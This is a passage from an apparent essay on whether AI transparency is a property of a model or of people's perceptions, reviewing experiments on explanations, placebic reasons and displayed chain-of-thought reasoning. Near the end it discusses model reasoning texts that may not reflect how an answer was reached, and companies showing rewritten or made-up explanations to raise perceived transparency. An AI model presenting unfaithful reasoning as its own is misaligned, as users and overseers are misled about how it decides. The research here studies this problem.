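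An applicant who is sure she knows why the bank refused her may be wrong, and she may then fix the wrong problem, apply again and be refused again. Some other qualities, such as comfort, depend entirely on how things seem. If everyone who sits in a chair finds it comfortable, no discovery could show that they were all mistaken.

An experiment that Hein and colleagues ran to test their scale illustrates the problem. They had 73 people talk to a humanoid robot called Pepper, which appeared to guess their age and name a plant they showed it. An operator in the next room was playing the robot's replies, and each age guess was the age the participant had given earlier, plus one year. For about half of the participants, the robot also explained how it had supposedly made its guesses. These participants rated its transparency at 4.69 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.96 for the rest, and one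 wrote that the robot "precisely explained" how it had guessed. On a strict perception view, the robot became more transparent by explaining something that never happened. The explanation accounted for about 8% of the variation in ratings, and people's existing attitudes to robots for about 15%.

*Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022) distinguishes transparent explanations, which reveal how a model works, from persuasive ones, which get people to click or buy and need not be honest. If a regulator judged companies by perceived transparency alone, a company might score as well with a persuasive explanation as with a true one.

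Hein and colleagues accept that people can be wrong about whether a technology is transparent, and they state that their scale is not meant to show whether it actually is. Under their working definition, a technology is actually transparent when people have an adequate mental model of it. They treat perceived transparency as a separate variable, worth measuring because it affects how people react. Criminologists survey fear of crime for much the same reason, and they do not treat the answers as a substitute for crime figures. This is a good defence of the scales, but it is inconsistent with the claim that transparency *is* a perception. Their definition of actual transparency fits the relational view, because it depends on people's mental models of the technology.

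Schrills and colleagues also suggest comparing people's scores on the scale with their performance to find users who have a false impression of their own awareness. Schrills and Franke (2023) had earlier used the concept to study automated insulin delivery, where a patient who wrongly thinks she can predict the system could come to harm. Researchers can also use questionnaires to find out what people want to know. In the robot experiment, participants most wanted to know how far they could trust the robot (6.45 out of 7) and what personal data it used (6.22). They were least interested in how it worked (5.26), although the usual definition of transparency is mostly about that.

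The defence also depends on perceived transparency predicting what people do, and the evidence for this is fairly thin. Scores on the scale that Schrills and colleagues tested correlated with trust at 0.53 among users of the contact-tracing app, but at only 0.30 among Spotify users. In the study by Hellmann and colleagues, people who felt they understood why a service recommended something were more willing to follow its advice. People who felt they understood what data it used were slightly more willing in the raw figures, but less willing once the analysis allowed for other factors. All of these results are correlations between answers that the same people gave in the same survey, and none of the studies recorded whether anyone went on to use, challenge or abandon a system.

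## Whether transparency changes when the model stays the same

People's ratings of a system can change when the system itself doesn't. It is harder to say whether the system's transparency can change in the same way. If a model's transparency changes when only its presentation, its reader or the situation changes, then transparency isn't a property of the model alone. Similarly, a key's ability to open a door depends on the lock as well as the key, so replacing the lock can take that ability away. Changing the lock doesn't affect the key's length, which is a property of the key alone.

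Of the four views, only the relational and perception views imply that a new reader changes how transparent a model is. Under the disclosure view, transparency changes only when the maker releases or withdraws information. Under the structural view, it doesn't change while the model stays the same.

### Four ways of presenting the same predictions

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) varied how a model was presented. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses before collecting data. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model, the same kind of formula as the bank's.

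Some participants had a model that used two features of each apartment, its number of bathrooms and its floor area. Others had one that used eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Each model had a clear version, which displayed its coefficients, and a black-box version, which showed only the inputs and the predicted price. The two-feature model added $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot. Every participant saw all eight features of each apartment. The team chose apartments for which the two models predicted the same price to the nearest $100,000, so with one exception all the groups saw identical predictions.

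The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups, one of which had no model. After practising on 10 apartments, the groups with a model went through 12 new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. This let the team measure how well people predicted the model, how closely they followed it, and whether they corrected it when it was badly wrong.

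The last two apartments tested whether people would correct a model's mistakes. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms. The other, which the team invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Neither model used the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so both priced the apartments far too high.

People who saw the clear two-feature model were significantly better at predicting its output than the other groups. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people followed the eight-feature black box. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the average participant. They reported slightly more confidence in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant when the team repeated the experiment.

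Surprisingly, people with a clear model stayed closer to the model's inflated price for the unusual three-bathroom apartment than people with a black box did. Their estimates were also less accurate than the black-box group's on the unusual two-bathroom apartment, which had a real selling price. People with no model did better on that apartment than people with one.

| Experiment | Participants | What the team changed | Correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment |
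|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Worse with a clear model |
| 2 | 750 | Divided all prices by ten, to match typical US prices | Worse with a clear model |
| 3 | 1,000 | Asked for people's own estimates before introducing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Used only the two-feature model, and warned half the participants about unusual apartments | Worse with a clear model, but no significant difference after a warning |

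The third experiment also used a finer measure of how far people follow a model, called weight of advice. It is the distance a person moves towards the model's prediction, as a share of the gap between their first estimate and that prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box, or between black-box predictions labelled "Model" and those labelled "Human Expert".

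### Why seeing more could mean noticing less

The clear eight-feature model gave people the most information. But in the first two experiments, the people who had it were the worst at predicting its output, strayed furthest from its predictions on ordinary apartments, and made the least accurate estimates of their own. The team found this only when they reanalyzed the data after the fourth experiment, and their tests compared this group with the other three combined, so it is weaker evidence than the results they had planned to look for.

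The result is still odd, because people with the clear eight-feature model could have ignored the coefficients and guessed from the practice examples, as people with a black box had to. The coefficients seem to have distracted them. To use the model properly, they needed eight multiplications per apartment instead of two. One coefficient may also have looked like a mistake, because the model lowered its price estimate for each additional room to make up for counting bedrooms and bathrooms separately.

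Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that information overload also explained the failure to correct the model. People who were busy with coefficients may not have noticed that a small apartment had three bathrooms. Another possible explanation was that, in the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate while their guess about the model's prediction was still on the screen. People with the clear two-feature model had guessed its prediction accurately, but that prediction was too high for these apartments, and seeing the high number may have pulled their own estimate up. People with a black box had apparently assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower than it actually predicted, and this mistake may have helped their final estimates.

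The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, which eliminated this pull. Participants saw the three-bathroom apartment again, and an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Half of them saw no warning, and in that group people with a clear model again stayed closer to its inflated prices. The other half saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved their estimates, and the clear model's disadvantage fell to almost exactly zero for the first apartment. For the stranger one, a smaller gap remained in the same direction, but it was not significant (p = 0.10).

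This supports the overload explanation, since a warning should help most where people had failed to notice something. The third experiment fits too, because people who had priced every apartment themselves had already looked closely at each one. But the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, and two coefficients are not much to take in. People may have found the inflated price more convincing because they could see where it came from, and a warning would have countered that as well. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but under either one, showing people how a model works can make them worse at noticing when it fails.

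The researchers saw from the model's coefficients that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the unusual apartments. They note that designing them would have been much harder with a black box. But seeing the same coefficients made participants less likely to notice the model's mistakes.

### What counts as the same model

Some of these comparisons change the model. The two-feature and eight-feature models are different formulas that happen to agree on the chosen apartments, and anyone who holds the structural view would expect the shorter one to be easier to predict. Counting operations would also rank the shorter one as simpler, but each model's count would stay the same whether or not anyone could see its coefficients.

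Comparing a clear model with a black-box version of the same formula is fairer, but hiding the coefficients changes what people have access to, and Lipton's definition of simulatability assumes that they have the weights. The comparison therefore shows only what nobody disputes, that disclosure can change while a model stays the same, as when a company publishes its weights and later withdraws them.

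The red warning in the fourth experiment is the cleanest test. Everyone with the clear two-feature model had the same formula, coefficients and apartments. The only difference was whether they saw the warning, two sentences about the layout, and it changed how well they corrected the model. If transparency includes being able to tell when a model has gone wrong, then transparency varied while the model and the disclosure of its coefficients stayed the same.

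Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested how far these findings generalise. They used a similar group of people and a similar subject, the prices of Airbnb listings, but did not repeat the experiments exactly. Their 796 participants each saw ten pairs of bar charts showing which features had mattered most to two models' predictions. For each pair, they had to say which model would be more accurate in practice. The number of features listed, which ranged from one to 19, had no detectable effect on whether people chose correctly.

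This is compatible with the finding that people can predict a two-feature model more easily, because Dinu and colleagues varied the length of the explanation, and choosing the better of two models is a different task from predicting one. But it suggests that how well people can predict a model is a poor guide to how well they can judge it. The best type of chart also depended on the data. Charts for a simple linear model did best when other factors were equal, but worst on data with many empty entries, where people chose correctly only 47% of the time.

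Dinu and colleagues showed a control group charts of random numbers, which contain no information about the models. On the data with many empty entries, this group was still right 60% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people picked the model with the lower error on the screen, although the instructions had told them not to. That rule gives the right answer in six of the ten pairs. Some of what looks like understanding in such experiments may come from shortcuts of this kind.

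### The same numbers, read by different people

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups who watched the same videos: 96 students from a university AI course and 83 people with no knowledge of AI or programming. The groups were similar in age and level of education. The videos showed three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers.

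The robots ran the same software and took the same steps, but "thought out loud" in different ways. One gave reasons for its moves in plain English. Another only announced each move, with sentences such as "I will move right". The third displayed unlabelled numbers. These were Q-values, the software's estimates of how much reward each possible move would eventually bring. The robot always made the move with the highest Q-value.

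In one sense the third robot was the most transparent, because its numbers determined its moves. But no one could learn from the numbers why one move had a higher value than another, and participants did not know what the numbers were.

Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including how understandable and how intelligent they seemed. The robot that gave reasons ranked first overall. The groups disagreed more about the robot that gave numbers. The students' odds of ranking it higher were about twice the other group's across all five qualities, and almost nine times as high for understandability alone. But both groups found it harder to understand than the robot that only announced its moves.

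The written comments help explain these rankings. A few students worked out that the robot chose the move with the highest number, and fewer guessed that the numbers measured expected reward. Many others could not interpret the numbers but believed they could use them later to find faults. One wrote that the robot's output would be the most useful for debugging "if I were to understand what that numbers mean". Students also found the numerical robot harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but rated it more intelligent.

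Some people in the other group were impressed by the numbers because they could not read them. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent". They found the plain announcements more useful, because these confirmed that the robot was doing what it said it would do. The researchers had included the announcements only as a baseline and did not expect anyone to find them informative. They conclude that the "ability" in "explainability" depends on who is looking.

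In *Explainability Pitfalls*, an earlier paper about the same study, Ehsan and Riedl (2021) point out that nobody had tried to mislead the participants. The numbers were real, yet both groups trusted them too much. Ehsan and Riedl call such unintended harm a pitfall, to distinguish it from deliberately deceptive design. They add that a dishonest company could exploit the same reaction by displaying made-up numbers.

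The study is better evidence about perceptions than about understanding, because participants ranked the robots and gave their reasons but never had to predict a robot's next move. Ehsan and colleagues also could not assign people to have a background in AI, and the two groups differed in other ways. One group was students who had recently sat exams on this type of software, and the other was people who do paid tasks online. The comments from the few students who decoded the numbers are therefore especially valuable. These students worked out the robot's decision rule from a display from which most other viewers learned nothing, although the robot was the same for everyone.

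*Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025) similarly reports that the more experienced participants generally found two explanation systems easy to understand, while only one of the less experienced participants did. These results are also self-reported, so the difference could partly reflect experienced people's greater confidence.

Humphreys defines opacity relative to a person and a time, so we would expect differences like these. The students' coursework also illustrates the role of time, because presumably few of them could have guessed what the numbers meant before the course.

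### The same person in a different situation

The survey by Smith and colleagues covers differences between people and between situations, but it is much more useful for situations. Among policymakers, 49% said that current practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 28% of end-users.

The groups largely agreed on what transparency is for, though builders put fairness among their top two goals, while the others put safety and reliability there. All three groups gave the 13 features an average importance rating between 82 and 84 on a scale from 0 to 100.

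End-users, policymakers and builders differed mainly on whether the features were available. Smith and colleagues calculated a "gap" for each feature by subtracting the percentage of people who said it was available from its importance score. In the text, the average gap is 35 points for end-users, 22 for policymakers and 17 for builders. A note to a figure gives slightly different values of 35.6, 23.0 and 19.4.

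These gaps can't show that transparency varies while the model stays the same, because respondents judged different tools. Each chose the AI tool they had used most recently or one they used regularly. Builders may use tools that provide more information, and they may also be better at finding it. For instance, 80% of builders said that information about privacy was available, compared with 66% of end-users, though most AI tools have a privacy policy. When asked about independent audits, 121 of the 400 respondents could not say whether their tool had any, and the team left these answers out of the calculation.

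The survey's scenarios come closer to the test because the same end-users responded to two of them. Everyone first imagined asking a chatbot where the magnetic north pole is and chose the three kinds of further information they would find most useful. End-users then did the same for a question about a headache that had lasted four hours. The share who chose usage limits (what the system should and should not be used for) rose from 12% to 44%.

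In their second scenario, builders chose between models for a customer chatbot, and 38% wanted usage limits, up from 15%. The share who picked at least one item about how companies build and oversee a model, such as its training data or independent audits, rose from 56% to 77%. Policymakers' choices changed less, perhaps because in their second scenario they were still judging a chatbot's answer, as a user would, rather than making a decision about regulation.

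Part of the rise among end-users may come from the wording. In the scenario about the pole, the usage limit restricted the system to "educational study support" and ruled out "final academic claims", which doesn't much help someone who wants to know where the pole is. In the headache scenario, the limit was advice not to use the system for diagnosis and to see a medical professional. The second statement is more useful, and some people might have chosen an equally useful one in the first scenario.

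Even without this problem, the scenarios measure what people want to know, not how much they can see or understand. They therefore don't show whether a person's purpose changes how transparent a chatbot is, or only which part of it the person asks about.

### Builders who need different things from one system

For *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), Naik, Passi and colleagues interviewed 13 people at a large technology company who build multi-agent systems, in which several language models divide up a task and send one another messages. Eight had technical jobs, such as software developer, and five had other roles, such as designer or product manager. All 13 also used such systems at work.

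They meant different things by transparency. One wanted open code and everything else outsiders would need to reproduce the results. Another wanted users to know what a system can't do, because people rarely learn this from a product's publicity. Several wanted a complete record of what each agent knew and did, so that developers could find where an error started. Those who worked with sensitive data wanted to be able to trace how the system had used it.

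These needs can conflict within a single system. Naik and colleagues point out that the details a developer needs may overwhelm a user, while a summary simple enough for the user may leave out what an auditor needs. For example, if five agents exchange 200 messages to plan a business trip, the full log might show a developer which agent got the dates wrong. The traveller would probably learn more from a short note that the hotel booking starts a day late.

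The interviewees also disagreed about when transparency matters. One said that developers usually start thinking about it only "when things don't go as expected". Another described the catch-22 in the title, in which companies need transparency before they can rely on a system in the long term but don't ask for it until someone has convinced them that the system works. On this account, a log that nobody wanted can later become essential without any change to the agents.

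The interviews are good evidence of how people who build these systems use the word. They don't test whether anyone understood a system better or worse, and the interviewees had built different systems. A small group from one company also can't show how common each meaning is.

### The reply that only understanding changed

The results so far are consistent with the view that transparency belongs to the model. People's ability to predict and correct the model varied in the apartment experiments, their interpretations varied in the robot study, and their priorities varied in the survey. All of these could vary while a model's transparency stayed the same.

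Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues use the words in much the same way. In their experiments, "transparency" means whether the coefficients are visible, which the researchers decided for each group. In the 2021 version of their paper, they describe interpretability as a "fundamentally human" property that nobody can set or measure directly. Transparency, the number of features and the design of the screen are among the things that may influence it. This usage keeps transparency separate from what people understand, but it differs from the structural view because the researchers could change a model's transparency without changing its formula.

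Keeping the two separate lets researchers say that transparency made people worse at catching mistakes, which was the most important finding of the experiments. If transparency meant that people understand a model, that statement would be close to a contradiction. On the relational view, researchers would have to say that showing the coefficients made the two-feature model more transparent to people who wanted to predict it, and less transparent to the same people when they needed to notice its errors. That is accurate but harder to say, and it makes the surprise less obvious.

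If transparency is only a matter of structure or visible coefficients, as the reply holds, it may not help the people who are supposed to benefit from it, and in these experiments it sometimes harmed them. Anyone who wants transparency because it helps people understand a model then has to argue for that separately, with evidence about those people.

A compromise is to treat transparency as a disposition, like fragility. A wine glass wrapped in foam doesn't break when someone drops it, but it is still fragile because it would break under ordinary conditions. A model could be transparent in the same way if people would understand it under suitable conditions, even when a cluttered display or a lack of training prevents them. People's understanding can therefore vary while the model's transparency stays the same.

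For glass, everyone roughly agrees that the ordinary conditions are a hard floor and a fall of about a metre. For models, the conditions include a reader, some amount of training, a screen layout and a task, and the experiments show that each can matter. People who were warned about odd layouts could correct the clear two-feature model about as well as the black box, but people who weren't warned did worse with the clear model. Neither condition is obviously the ordinary one, so the compromise works only once somebody has chosen a standard reader and situation, much as Beisbart chose the average scientist.

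### Whether the dispute is only about a word

We can test whether a dispute is only about a word by banning the word and seeing whether people still disagree. Without the word "transparency", all sides can give the same account of the apartment experiments. Some people saw the model's coefficients and others didn't. People with two coefficients predicted the model's output best, people with eight predicted it worst, and those who could see coefficients were usually slower to question an absurd price. The test at the start of this section can't settle the matter by itself, because each side can describe any change in its own terms.

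To that extent the dispute is about words. But "transparent" is also a word of praise, and laws, contracts and company policies require transparency, so the word's meaning affects what people have to do. Smith and colleagues point out that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act mainly require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI or with something AI has made. They report that only 13% to 15% of end-users and builders made this a priority, compared with a third of policymakers. They recommend calling such rules "disclosure" laws, because the word "transparency" may suggest that the larger problem has been solved.

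What people mean by transparency also affects which fixes they consider. Engineers who believe that a model's structure makes it opaque will look for a simpler model. In the fourth apartment experiment, the model was already about as simple as it could be, and a warning helped without changing it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest asking people for their own estimate before they see the model's, and hiding the coefficients until someone asks for them. Hiding the coefficients may help people understand more, even though it seems to reduce transparency if the word means disclosure.

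Suppose a regulator requires every lender to use a transparent model. If transparency is structural, the bank can show that it complies by handing over its three weights, and it will keep complying as long as it uses the same formula. If transparency is a relation to applicants, the bank has to find out what its applicants can work out from the letters it sends them. If it then opens branches in a region where many people read a different language, it could break the rule even though its model hasn't changed.

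## Whether feeling informed shows that a person understands

A bank that wants to know whether applicants can follow its letters can ask them or test them. Asking is cheaper, and it is good enough if people can tell how well they understand something. If they often can't, their ratings don't show whether a model is transparent in any sense that involves understanding. Researchers can compare answers to questionnaires about perceived transparency with test scores, because the questions are mostly about whether people understand.

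### The illusion of explanatory depth

Many people think they know how a zip works until they try to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. Gaviria and Corredor describe the original procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024). Participants learned a 1-to-7 scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items such as zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. When they rated themselves again, they gave lower scores.

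People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. One proposed reason is that people can easily check whether they know a capital city but can't easily tell when an explanation is complete. The finding has held up well, and Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found again that people overestimate their understanding of everyday devices, in three studies with 607 people.

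### Explanations of a loan model

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who read explanations of an AI model. Participants acted as private lenders on a website. They saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with a model's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees (here 100). A person can follow one small tree but not the combined behaviour of 100.

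The explanations used Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for dividing a joint result fairly among the players who produced it. Here the players are the facts about the borrower. The calculation starts from 32%, the share of borrowers in the data who defaulted, and adds or subtracts percentage points for each fact so that the total equals the model's estimate. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the estimate by seven points. The same fact could have a different effect on another borrower's estimate, because the estimate also depends on combinations of facts.

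Participants, 107 online and 40 on a video call with a researcher, rated their understanding several times on a scale from 1 to 7. A 1 meant they could name the facts the model used, and a 4 meant they understood the relative importance of these facts. A 7 meant they understood the exact effect of each value and how the facts interacted.

| When people rated their understanding | Online | On a call |
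|---|---|---|
| After studying the predictions alone | 4.33 | – |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After taking a test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The test had eight questions. In six, people chose which of five ranges the model's estimate would fall in. In the other two, they picked the riskiest or safest of three requests. Someone guessing would get about 1.9 right on average. The online group averaged 2.66 and the group on the call 2.85, so people had learned something about the model. The study can't show how much of this they learned from the explanations, because everyone who took the test had seen them.

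In the online group, people's ratings of their own understanding barely changed when they wrote down how the model worked or took the test, and fell only when they saw their results. People on the call, who spent more than twice as long exploring the explanations, had already lowered their ratings after trying to write down how the model worked.

The last row of the table is a problem for the perception view. At that stage, people saw the model's answer to every test question, with an explanation, so they presumably knew more about the model than before. But the online group rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations. If transparency were a perception, learning more about the model would have made it less transparent.

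The size of the drop is less informative. The scale and the test don't match well, since someone at level 4 may know that credit history matters most and still be unable to say whether the model puts a risk at 29% or 45%. Meyers et al. (2023) also found, in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, that trying to explain how a zip works lowers people's ratings of how well they understand how snow forms. A failed explanation seems to make people more modest in general, so a lower rating may not mean that they have discovered a gap in their knowledge of that topic. The test scores are better evidence because they directly measure what people could predict.

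Chromik and colleagues give a plausible reason why these explanations mislead. People who can name the parts of a thing tend to think they know how it works, and Shapley values give each part a number but don't show how the parts interact. Six of the people on the call thought aloud as they worked. Some assumed that more dependents would always push the estimate in the same direction, and when they found exceptions, they judged the AI illogical.

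### Explanations with nothing in them

A placebic explanation looks like an explanation but adds no information. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher approached people at a library's copy machine and asked to go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed when given no reason, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies".

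Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same thing with a diet app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Their 30 participants, all with a background in IT, planned meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten read that the algorithm used the details to calculate the calories and nutrients the mother needed.

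Eight of the ten people given placebic explanations agreed that they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with six of the ten given real explanations and two of the ten given none. But four of the six who agreed in the real-explanation group agreed strongly, while none of the eight in the placebic group did. The app recommended salad for lunch, which four people in each group given explanations chose and nobody in the group without explanations did.

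With ten people per group, these numbers are only suggestive, and the researchers did not run significance tests. The app was also a mock-up, so even the "real" explanations described calculations that never took place. The study shows that a sentence containing "because" may be enough to make people feel informed, but Eiband and colleagues did not test what participants understood.

Empty explanations don't always reassure people. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) cites two earlier studies in which placebic explanations reassured people only when the explanations seemed to come from a human.

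### A pension task with a test at the end

Shymanski and colleagues also ran their own experiment, which included the test that the diet study lacked. They had 189 people in the United States practise choosing when someone should start claiming Social Security, the state pension. People who claim later get larger monthly payments for fewer years, so the best age to claim depends on how long they will live. For a married couple, it can also depend on the difference between the two pensions.

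Participants practised on ten cases. After each answer, they saw the best age according to an online calculator and how many years they were off. One group of 63 saw nothing else. Another 63 also got a placebic explanation from an "AI agent", for example that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. The remaining 63 got an informative one, for example that this person would live a long time and should therefore file later to get larger monthly payments. The researchers had written the informative explanations themselves to reflect how the calculator works. Everyone then took a test on ten new cases, with no explanations and a bonus for accuracy.

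On the test, people who had read informative explanations were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for placebic explanations and 2.87 for none. People did clearly better with informative explanations than with placebic ones, on both error (p = 0.003) and the bonus (p = 0.008). The evidence that informative explanations were better than none is weaker, because the difference in error narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.07), though the difference in the bonus passed it (p = 0.04). The two measures can disagree because the bonus fell by a quarter for each year of error, so people lost as much of it for an error of four years as for one of eight. Placebic explanations were no better than none on either measure.

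The two groups given explanations were equally satisfied with the agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. But two of the three statements used to measure satisfaction were about enjoying the agent or the collaboration, and people can enjoy something without thinking they have learned from it. Three other statements were more closely related to whether people felt they understood, such as "The agent's explanations helped me understand the scenarios better." The informative group scored somewhat higher on these, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). Shymanski and colleagues could not show that the groups were equal on them either. The study is therefore good evidence that people may like an empty explanation as much as an informative one, but weaker evidence that they feel equally well informed by it.

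Some ratings also tracked performance. People who found the explanations more helpful, or who felt that the practice had prepared them well, made smaller errors in the test. These ratings accounted for about 10% and 15% of the variation in errors, respectively. Participants saw their error after every test question and filled in the survey afterwards, so even these figures may overstate how well people can judge themselves without such feedback, as when an applicant has just read a letter from her bank.

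The task tested knowledge of pensions more than knowledge of a model. A retired benefits adviser could have done well without understanding anything about the agent. Participants who found out which ages the calculator favored did learn something about how it behaves, but they could have learned this from a leaflet. Shymanski and colleagues accept that their findings may apply mainly to systems that teach people about an unfamiliar subject.

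### When ratings and scores move in opposite directions

In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) tested people's understanding of a model directly, in a situation much like the refused applicant's. He asked 400 adults in France to imagine that a bank's algorithm had turned down their request for 1,500 euros. A quarter of them got no explanation. Another quarter saw the actual rule behind the decision, a points system like the bank's formula. For the rest, the algorithm was a small neural network. A quarter of the participants saw Shapley values for it, and the last quarter saw counterfactuals, meaning the loan amount or duration that would have changed the decision.

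Participants first rated three statements from 1 to 7. They then answered two factual questions on each topic, for a score from 0 to 2.

| | No explanation | Points system | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they understood the algorithm | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Knew what had counted for or against them | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Felt able to change the request and get the loan | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
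| Knew which changes would help | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Felt able to predict the result of another request | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
| Knew how other facts would affect the result | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

People given the points system felt they understood more than people given Shapley values, but they scored lower on the matching questions (1.36 versus 1.52). John-Mathews compared each explanation only with no explanation, so it is unclear whether this gap is more than chance. The questions also favored Shapley values, because they asked whether particular facts had counted for or against the applicant, which is what Shapley values show. On the other two topics, people given the points system scored highest, so their confidence was mostly justified.

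The lower rows of the table are better evidence that people can feel better informed without knowing more. Shapley values made people feel more able to get the loan on a second attempt, but these people knew hardly more about how to get it than those given no explanation. Common sense didn't help, because this algorithm was more likely to approve a larger loan. Counterfactuals made people feel more able to predict the algorithm's decision on another request but made them significantly worse at it, so a bank that relied on people's own ratings would wrongly conclude that the counterfactuals had helped. John-Mathews suspects that the counterfactuals drew attention to the loan's amount and duration and away from everything else.

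Explanations can also give people a false impression of what a system can do. For *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) showed 160 people the answers that AI systems gave to questions about pictures. In half of the cases, the system had received the picture in black and white, but participants saw it in colour and didn't know about the change. The researchers chose pictures for which each system answered correctly in colour and incorrectly in black and white. Half of the participants saw only the answers, while the others also saw the system's written explanations.

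In the black-and-white cases, the systems had no colours to recognise. People who saw only the answers gave them average scores between 1.69 and 1.84 out of 5 for recognising colours. With explanations, the averages were between 1.93 and 2.36. The explanations often mentioned colours. One system answered that a picture showed autumn because "the trees are green and the grass is dry", apparently guessing that trees are green. The scores stayed low because the answers were wrong, and most people were not convinced that the systems could see colour. But the explanations made people's opinions less accurate, although the researchers had expected them to expose the fault.

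### Models that show their reasoning

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and some chatbots display it. This can look like the ideal explanation to a user, because the text seems to be the process that produced the answer. *Watching AI Think* (2026), a study of chatbots that show their thinking to people seeking help, cites earlier work in which displayed reasoning made users feel more in control, more confident and more aware of the assumptions behind an answer.

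The effect depends on how readable the reasoning is. Participants interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that the reasoning was too long and repetitive, and they struggled to follow it when the model went back and corrected itself. Several preferred to check the answer online or against what they already knew. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated summaries and after-the-fact explanations based on R1's reasoning as easier to follow than the reasoning itself. A company that wanted high ratings for transparency would therefore do better to show users a rewritten version than what the model wrote.

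Sometimes confidence and performance rise together. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far one party should trust another, with and without a language model's step-by-step explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their reported confidence by 25%. The result is encouraging, but the study was small. Volunteers could also have improved by adopting the model's correct conclusions without understanding how it reached them.

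A separate question is whether the displayed text reflects what produced the answer. Sieker and colleagues draw on a distinction between plausible explanations, which seem right to users, and faithful ones, which reflect the model's internal reasoning. R1 uses the text it has written so far to compute each new word, so the displayed reasoning can affect the answer. But the answer may also depend on something missing from the text, and some of the displayed steps may make no difference.

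Researchers can change or delete a step in a model's written reasoning and check whether the rest changes. For example, a language model that handles loans might write that an applicant has missed a payment and then refuse her. If it still refuses her after someone deletes that sentence, the sentence was not needed for the refusal, although a reader would assume that it was. The model may have reacted to the missed payment on her application form, or to something else, such as her address. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) used interventions on individual steps, and its title states its conclusion about readers of such texts.

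Users of these models can therefore misread the reasoning, or they can understand it fully and still be misled because it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. A reading-comprehension test would catch only the first problem. To catch the second, a researcher has to ask people to predict what the model will do in a new case, then compare their predictions with what it does.

Researchers don't always test users. In the study of AI-written explanations by Truss and colleagues, people only rated their own understanding and trust. But *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment that measured both perceptions and performance. Participants checked a model's reasoning and could correct it, and the model then rewrote the later steps. This lets researchers see whether people found the mistakes.

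### What tests miss

A defender of self-reports can reply that a test also captures only part of understanding. A lender might know which facts a model ignores, and have good reasons to object, without being able to predict its estimate to within 20 percentage points. She would get no credit for this on Chromik and colleagues' test. Test results also depend on the questions. In John-Mathews's study, people with Shapley values scored highest on questions about what had counted for or against them, but scored barely higher than people with no explanation on the other two topics.

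Predicting a model may not be the skill that matters, either. In the apartment experiments, the people who were best at predicting the model were often slower to correct its mistakes. Shymanski and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and others that criticises both self-reports and tests of people's mental models as guides to how well people and AI perform together. Participants in online tests can also get another AI to answer for them. The experiment on user-centric reasoning excluded 36 people who had repeatedly copied text from the questions or answers.

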